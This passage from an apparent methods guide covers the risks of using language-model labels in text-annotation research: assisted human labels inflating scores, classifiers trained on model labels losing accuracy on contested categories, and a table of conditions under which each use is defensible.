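It also makes the model look better than it is. GPT-4's average F1 score was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Llama's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79. Some of the increase may come from better labels, since a person choosing among 20 themes can easily overlook one that a suggestion would bring to mind. But a researcher can't tell how much, because the labels are no longer independent of the model being evaluated.

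For the same reason, assisted labels can't provide the correction described above. In the earlier example, people rejected 15 of the model's labels in a sample of 100, which lowered the total from 500 to 350. If the reviewers had seen the labels first and accepted ten of those 15, the corrected total would have been 450. The remaining error would go unnoticed, and the reviewers' high agreement with one another would make the labels look reliable.

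### Classifiers trained on model labels

Running a large model on millions of texts is expensive, so researchers sometimes have it label a few thousand and train a small classifier on those labels. Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, compared this with training on the datasets' original labels. They trained each classifier five times and recorded its average F1 score and the share of texts that received the same label in all five runs.

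| Dataset | Original labels | Labels from Qwen2.5-3B | Labels from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, F1 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.93 |
| Product categories, F1 | 0.96 | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Political manifestos, F1 | 0.79 | 0.42 | 0.61 |
| Hateful and offensive tweets, F1 | 0.75 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| Film reviews, same label in all runs | 90% | 90% | 87% |
| Product categories, same label in all runs | 95% | 70% | 69% |
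| Political manifestos, same label in all runs | 82% | 50% | 30% |
| Hateful and offensive tweets, same label in all runs | 89% | 47% | 77% |

Model labels worked almost as well as the original ones for training classifiers on film reviews, most of which are clearly positive or negative. They worked much worse for manifestos and tweets, where the classifiers had particular trouble with the rarer categories. Accuracy doesn't fully reflect this problem. On the tweets, using the 7B model's labels lowered accuracy from 91% to 84%, but it lowered the F1 score, which gives each category equal weight, from 0.75 to 0.57. Classifiers trained on model labels also stopped improving earlier as the researchers added texts.

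Collecting more model labels can't remove a systematic error in them. Lu and Smith split the expected error of a classifier trained on model labels into the distance between the human and model labels and the distance between the model labels and what the classifier learns from them. More training data reduces only the second distance. If people split 60–40 on whether a kind of tweet is offensive and the model labels 90% of such tweets "offensive", a classifier trained on unlimited model labels will learn a 90–10 split.

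The researchers tried to find the unreliable labels and replace them with the original ones. Replacing the labels the model was least certain about helped little. Replacing those that changed when the prompt contained different examples worked better, raising the F1 score to 0.78 for manifestos and 0.74 for tweets. But this method can't detect errors the model makes every time, which Wu and Xiao found are common when a prompt leaves out a special definition.

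The labels came from two small models, so current models would probably do much better on most of these tasks. The comparison also treated only one label per text as correct. A classifier meant to learn how people disagree about a tweet needs to be trained on human vote shares, or on model probabilities that someone has checked against those shares.

### When each use is defensible

The table sets out what a researcher would need before relying on a model for each purpose.

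| Use | Conditions | Human labels |
|---|---|---|
| A group's share on individual texts | The group is large, only a few annotators are available, and the model estimates a percentage | Many votes on a sample of texts, to measure the model's bias |
| A group's average over many texts | Human labels correct the model's average | A random sample from each group |
| The spread of views on each text | The model's estimates match vote shares on new texts and identify which ones divide people | Preferably 20 or more votes per text on a sample |
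| The majority label | The minority view doesn't matter for the purpose, and the model passes a replacement test on the same task | At least three labels on about 100 texts |
| A later regression | Human labels correct the results, and the correction keeps the model's probabilities | A random sample covering every group or platform in the comparison |
| Training a classifier | The task is clear-cut, or people supply labels for rare and contested cases | A separate test set, with vote shares if disagreement matters |

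In every case, the people who provide the labels should work without seeing the model's answers. A result from one task or group is weak evidence about another, as the hate speech and restaurant review examples show.

With a limited number of human votes, a researcher has to trade off estimating the overall average against measuring disagreement on individual comments. Suppose the researcher can collect 1,000 votes on comments from a very large collection, where the average share of "offensive" votes is 30% and the shares vary moderately between comments (a variance of 0.05). With one vote on each of 1,000 comments, the typical error in the estimated average would be about 1.4 percentage points, but the researcher would learn almost nothing about which comments divide people. With twenty votes on each of 50 comments, the researcher could measure disagreement on those 50 fairly well, but the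 typical error in the average would rise to 3.4 points.

A researcher with no human labels cannot measure the model's bias. Disagreement between models can suggest which texts are ambiguous, but even the bounds that Nakamura and colleagues calculate from it require people to review a random sample. Uncorrected model labels are useful for exploring a collection or deciding which texts people should read first, because a mistake there wastes some time but does not become a finding about what people think.
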